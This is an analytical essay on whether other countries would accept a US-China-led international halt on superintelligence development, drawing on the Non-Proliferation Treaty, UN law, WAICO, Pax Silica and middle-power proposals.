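In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and which is based in Shanghai. Besides China, the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented it as a response to the Global South, the world's poorer countries. At the same event, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

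Most of these governments want more AI at low cost. Under the MIRI draft, they could keep using existing models and could build specialised systems for medicine or science, so a country that only uses AI would lose little at first. It would still give up any economic benefits better models might have brought. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, which gives governments a reason to join.

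The cap would affect more countries than one might expect. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a public model that anyone can inspect and use. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the draft's limit. At roughly $2 an hour for an H100 chip, renting enough computing power to reach the limit costs only about $1 million, so many governments could afford to exceed it. They would have to stop at a level that American and Chinese companies passed by 2023, while those companies could keep selling the better models they already had. The Brazilian or Indian government could reasonably complain that the halt made the two powers' temporary lead permanent.

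India is the most important of these countries. It has nuclear weapons and many skilled engineers, and it has refused for more than 50 years to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives other states privileges India lacks. It would probably want a place on any council before accepting limits on its own developers.

For now, the two powers are also using their influence to divide other countries. Washington runs Pax Silica, a coalition of about two dozen members that cooperate on AI, chips and minerals. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that the State Department was preparing to exclude countries that also joined China's group. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) quotes the draft letter to 35 governments: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. Kazakhstan, which has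 minerals that chipmakers need, had already joined both groups.

Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, and China has invited it to join WAICO. It was still considering the invitation in September, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common position on either group, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Joining WAICO might bring American technology sanctions, according to analysts whose views the Taiwanese outlet SUN Media gathered from foreign news reports, but it could also give Singapore more say over standards and make it less dependent on the United States. Singapore and the Philippines are the only ASEAN members in Pax Silica, while Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar helped found WAICO.

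If Washington and Beijing agreed on a halt, governments like Singapore's would no longer have to choose between them, and most would probably be relieved. This is a good argument for the MIRI team's optimism. But countries that have spent years playing the two off against each other would lose some bargaining power, and might worry about what else the two would decide together.

### Russia and other adversaries of Washington

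Russia trails far behind in AI and has few advanced chips. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and a halt would at least keep the United States from gaining that power. Russia might therefore favor the limits and object mainly to who enforces them. It would probably ask for a seat on the council, relief from sanctions, or both.

Chinese pressure would matter more than American pressure in getting Russia to accept limits. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has depended heavily on trade with China, and the United States has already used most of its economic sanctions against Russia. Russia would find a joint American and Chinese demand much harder to refuse than one from the United States alone.

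But China's influence also has limits. Well over 90% of North Korea's trade is with China, and China voted for UN sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. North Korea built dozens of nuclear weapons anyway, partly because China never pressed hard enough to risk the North Korean government's collapse. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions. Russia could similarly protect a country that hid AI chips.

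Neither Russia nor North Korea seems likely to build a superintelligence soon. Their refusal to accept limits would matter more later, if better algorithms made large numbers of chips unnecessary. They could also take in researchers whose work had become illegal elsewhere. A few hundred skilled people with government support might be a serious problem ten years into a halt.

### Accepting a rule that someone else wrote

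A government may obey a rule because it fears punishment, because obeying is in its interest, or because it thinks it ought to. The political scientist Ian Hurd distinguished these reasons in a 1999 article and called the last one legitimacy. In this sense, a rule made by the United States and China is legitimate when other governments think they ought to obey it, even though they didn't write it.

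If two powers banned the development of superintelligence and gave themselves the right to inspect other countries, other governments might resent the inspections even if they agreed that superintelligence was dangerous. They would be more likely to report signs of a violation if they had helped write the rules.

Inspectors looking for hidden chips would need the local government's help, because much of the evidence would come from local police, electricity companies and informants. A resentful government could be slow to pass it on without openly breaking the agreement. The coalition would have to watch that government more closely, leaving less attention for the others.

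### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nearest precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, and it treats countries unequally. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. Other members had to promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

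The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, though its terms seem like a poor bargain for most of the world. Many of the parties had no plans for a bomb and gained some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build one. Others wanted reactors. Governments without weapons also helped shape the text. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a committee of 18 nations in Geneva, and non-aligned countries got them to add a promise about disarmament. Italy and other American allies objected to a permanent treaty, so the parties agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. They made it permanent in 1995.

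Pressure also mattered, especially on allies. In the mid-1970s South Korea wanted to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. It gave up the plan after the United States warned that the purchase would endanger their whole relationship. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a reactor after a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA revealed a secret weapons programme. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions has discouraged many countries that depend on the United States from starting such programmes. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the Non-Proliferation Treaty to collusion between the superpowers, which both had an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else.

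The MIRI team could take encouragement from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, agreed on a rule, offered some benefits, pressed their own allies, and eventually got nearly every country to join. But pressure worked best on countries that relied on American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and now have nuclear weapons, and North Korea left in 2003. Scher and colleagues admit that such exceptions would be intolerable with superintelligence, because one would be enough to kill everyone.

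Some major countries also took a long time to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany signed in 1969 but did not ratify until 1975, and France and China didn't join until 1992, more than two decades after the treaty came into force. With AI, a coalition could not wait that long for major industrial countries to decide.

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised to pursue disarmament. They can cite as progress the fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. But none of the five has given up its weapons or offered a date for doing so, and all are modernising them. The treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined it.

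This resentment has made non-nuclear states slower to accept new obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Very few countries have left the treaty, because most still prefer a world with fewer nuclear powers, but many non-nuclear states refuse to make stricter inspections compulsory until the nuclear powers do more to disarm. A treaty on superintelligence would need frequent tightening as algorithms improved, so this reluctance would damage it more.

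### A council of two

The MIRI draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would accept the same limits on training that they impose on other countries. The draft is still unequal, mostly in who makes the decisions.

The United States and China would run the Executive Council at first, and it could act only if both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff. Other governments could suggest amendments to the agreement, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Any amendment the Council made would take effect for every member at once. By contrast, an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of a majority of parties and binds only the countries that ratify it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the treaty's inspections, has a board of 35 countries from every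 region.

The Council would also have to approve any surprise inspection, so the United States and China, unlike any other country, could each block an inspection of their own sites. The coalition's staff would have to give those two governments everything it learns, but other governments might see only a summary.

Scher and colleagues propose a small council for practical reasons. It can change the limits quickly if a new algorithm makes them obsolete, and no agreement will work unless the United States and China both support it. They expect the Council to add countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI, and they leave its eventual membership to negotiation. They would also hold a conference of all members every three years.

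One proposed route, presented as hypothetical, would start with Washington and Beijing making joint declarations, setting up secure channels and sending each other yearly reports on their most powerful systems. Interested countries would then report their own data centres using the same forms. The two powers would lead the talks on binding limits before the rest of the world joined. This sequence is realistic, but it leaves most governments out until the important terms are settled. The experience of 1967 and 1968 suggests letting other countries change the draft takes some time but makes them more willing to sign.

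A larger council might include, for example, the chip-supplying states, India, the European Union and an African country, without giving each a veto. Its decisions could require a large majority that included the United States and China, so either power could still block a proposal, but the two would need allies to pass anything new. The added delay might be dangerous in an emergency, though the draft already lets the director of the technical staff tighten some limits for 30 days without waiting for the Council.

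### Force without the Security Council

The UN Charter forbids countries to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. Article 51 allows a country to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force to keep the peace. The draft agreement appeals to Article 51. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger might require a country to strike in self-defence before anyone has built a superintelligence.

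Most international lawyers would find it hard to accept a strike on a data centre as self-defence. Many accept that a country may strike first if an attack is about to happen, but the traditional test is strict. The American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. A data centre that might produce a dangerous system in a year falls far short of that test. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

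Countries that signed the agreement would have accepted some of this risk in advance. Their promise not to retaliate against a justified attack might carry some legal weight, although lawyers could still dispute whether a country can consent to being bombed. Under the law of treaties, an agreement cannot impose duties on a country without its consent, so this one would not bind countries that never signed. Threatening unlawful force to get a signature would also void the treaty. Economic pressure would not, so a coalition that wanted its treaty upheld in court would have to rely on sanctions and inducements.

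The Security Council could help solve part of the problem, because its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Some governments complained that 15 countries were legislating for the world, but the Council's vote was unanimous. If the United States and China both supported a halt, only Russia, Britain and France could veto a similar resolution on superintelligence. Britain and France would probably agree in return for a real part in the decisions. Russia would demand major concessions, which might be worth making because a binding resolution would let other governments enforce the limits without seeming to just obey Washington and Beijing.

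An American strike without a recognised legal basis would look like many earlier uses of force that other countries considered illegal. Governments that disliked the precedent might refuse to share intelligence or let aircraft cross their territory, even if they shared the fear of superintelligence. A country with a small nuclear or AI programme of its own might decide it needed better protection against the coalition.

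### Whether the danger justifies unequal rules

Supporters of a halt can reply that fairness matters less than survival. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, a poor country gains more from an unequal treaty that works than from a fair one that arrives too late. Governments have accepted unequal terms before. In San Francisco in 1945, smaller countries led by Australia tried to limit the great powers' veto in the new Security Council. The great powers made clear that there would be no United Nations without the veto, and the smaller countries signed.

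This argument is good for people who already think the danger is large, but much less useful for persuading those who don't. A government that puts the risk at 1% will wonder whether two countries with most of the world's AI are using the risk as an excuse to stop everyone else from building it. That government also has some reason to distrust claims of emergency, since powerful states have often used them to justify what they wanted to do anyway.

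The argument is also about how unequal the rules must be to prevent the danger. A halt needs a strict limit on training and reliable inspections, but it is less clear why survival would depend on giving two governments a permanent veto or access to reports that others can't see. The United States and China would strengthen their case by giving up privileges that the halt doesn't need. For example, they could accept surprise inspections that they couldn't block, or let all members use the best existing models at the same price.

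The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats and officers, published *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) by its director, Thomas Greminger. He supports a proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risk, in which countries would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together. The compact is lighter than the MIRI draft and would be much easier for most governments to accept. It could prevent some disasters, but shared definitions would not stop a determined developer.

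### Restraint for others, dominance for the United States

Any American request for limits would also remind other governments of what President Trump has said. Greminger quotes his July remark that "America's goal must be to dominate the future". Støre, one of the leaders most eager for global rules, told Zeff and colleagues that he hears Trump saying "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition."

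In September, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. The New York Times reported his view that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." A government that heard this and then received an American demand to limit its own developers would suspect that the purpose was to protect America's lead. Trump has not offered any limit in return, whereas the nuclear powers at least offered to disarm eventually.

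Trump's position also differs from what many Americans tell pollsters. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns on the subject, which may have influenced its choice of questions, but more neutral pollsters have found similar worries. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. In a Pew survey that year, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

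Supporters of a halt can fairly say that the public is more cautious than its government. Miotti also points to support across parties, since Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, have both called for a ban on superintelligence. But telling a pollster that you want safety takes little effort. Fewer people might support a halt that cut the value of their pensions, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned China's progress. Few voters seem to choose a president mainly because of AI.

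Even a president who agreed with the public would need Congress's help to make a lasting promise. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but in 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, despite strong support in polls. The president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can abandon them just as easily. Other governments know this and would be reluctant to give up their own AI projects for an American promise that might last only until the next election. The promise would be more convincing if Congress first passed a law limiting American developers, though a later Congress could repeal that law.

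### The UN and China-led bodies

Several existing bodies could include more countries. The United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from around the world, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

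The panel assesses evidence but cannot make rules, and military AI is outside its remit. It could still help persuade governments. A finding that developers are losing control of their models would be harder to dismiss as American self-interest if scientists from China, India and Kenya had signed it. Climate scientists have played a similar role since 1988. Their reports have helped convince nearly every government that the climate is warming, but emissions have kept rising for most of that time, so the panel's influence may be limited.

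WAICO could become more than a place to discuss standards and training. Under its founding agreement, AI should be beneficial, safe and fair. If Beijing wanted limits on superintelligence, it could use the organisation to explain them to countries that distrust Washington, and many would probably listen. But the organisation has proposed no such limits, and few of its members have much influence over the supply of chips. American threats to exclude anyone who joins will also make it less useful as an intermediary between the two sides.

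The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that the American government promise in advance to halt its most advanced AI work for about a month once an intelligence explosion begins, and to invite other countries to a convention to write the necessary treaties. This would give them a say when it mattered most. But a month would be very short unless governments had drafts ready. The 50 countries that wrote the UN Charter needed two months, even with a draft that the great powers had prepared the year before. The United States would also have to stop its companies when they were most confident of winning, and officials would have to agree on when an intelligence explosion had begun.

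### Starting without the two giants

Some opponents of superintelligence propose that middle powers sign a binding treaty without waiting for the United States and China, then press both to join. Members would refuse to sell AI hardware to outsiders or buy AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines, members would respond together, escalating from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.

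The GDP threshold is fairly easy to reach. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have well over 20% of world GDP. But they have only about 9% of the world's people, so to meet the population threshold they would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and Ethiopia. A treaty of this kind therefore couldn't start with rich democracies alone, which would make it more legitimate but also slower to negotiate.

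Its main strength is that middle powers control parts of the chip supply that neither the United States nor China can replace quickly. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan stopped deliveries, American and Chinese developers would have only the chips they already had, which last only a few years. No other group of countries could constrain them as much without using force.

The countries with the most leverage are among the least free to use it. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence and live next to China. The Dutch company ASML depends on American parts, including light sources made in San Diego. Washington could offer one member of a coalition a good deal to leave and threaten another, without having to defeat all of it. Supporters of the plan suggest heavy penalties for members that leave, but these would also discourage governments from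 joining. Supporters accept that the plan would work only if middle powers were deeply worried about superintelligence, or at least about one or two countries using it to dominate everyone else.

Forethought proposes the opposite strategy. Middle powers would help the United States beat China and demand equal access to the best AI in return. They would make themselves hard to abandon by building data centres, buying shares in AI companies and adopting American models widely. If Washington cut them off, they would threaten to supply China instead. They would ask for a pause only if the United States seemed likely to dominate the world. This might protect British or Japanese interests, but it would speed up the American side of the race, and Taiwan seems unlikely to sell its best chips to Beijing. The plan also warns that alerting middle powers could bring superintelligence sooner.

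Less ambitious efforts have begun. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) describes a call by Canadian experts for Canada and the European Union to write a Middle Power Charter, partly modelled on the Atlantic Charter of 1941. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep some choice about the technology they use. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise them. The Netherlands and South Korea have led several rounds of international talks on military AI.

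These efforts are mostly about independence, and some could produce more AI developers. But governments that get used to acting together on AI could later agree on common tests for loss of control and keep any untested model, American or Chinese, out of their markets. Companies that ignored such a rule would lose a lot of revenue, and the governments could adopt it without agreement from Washington or Beijing.
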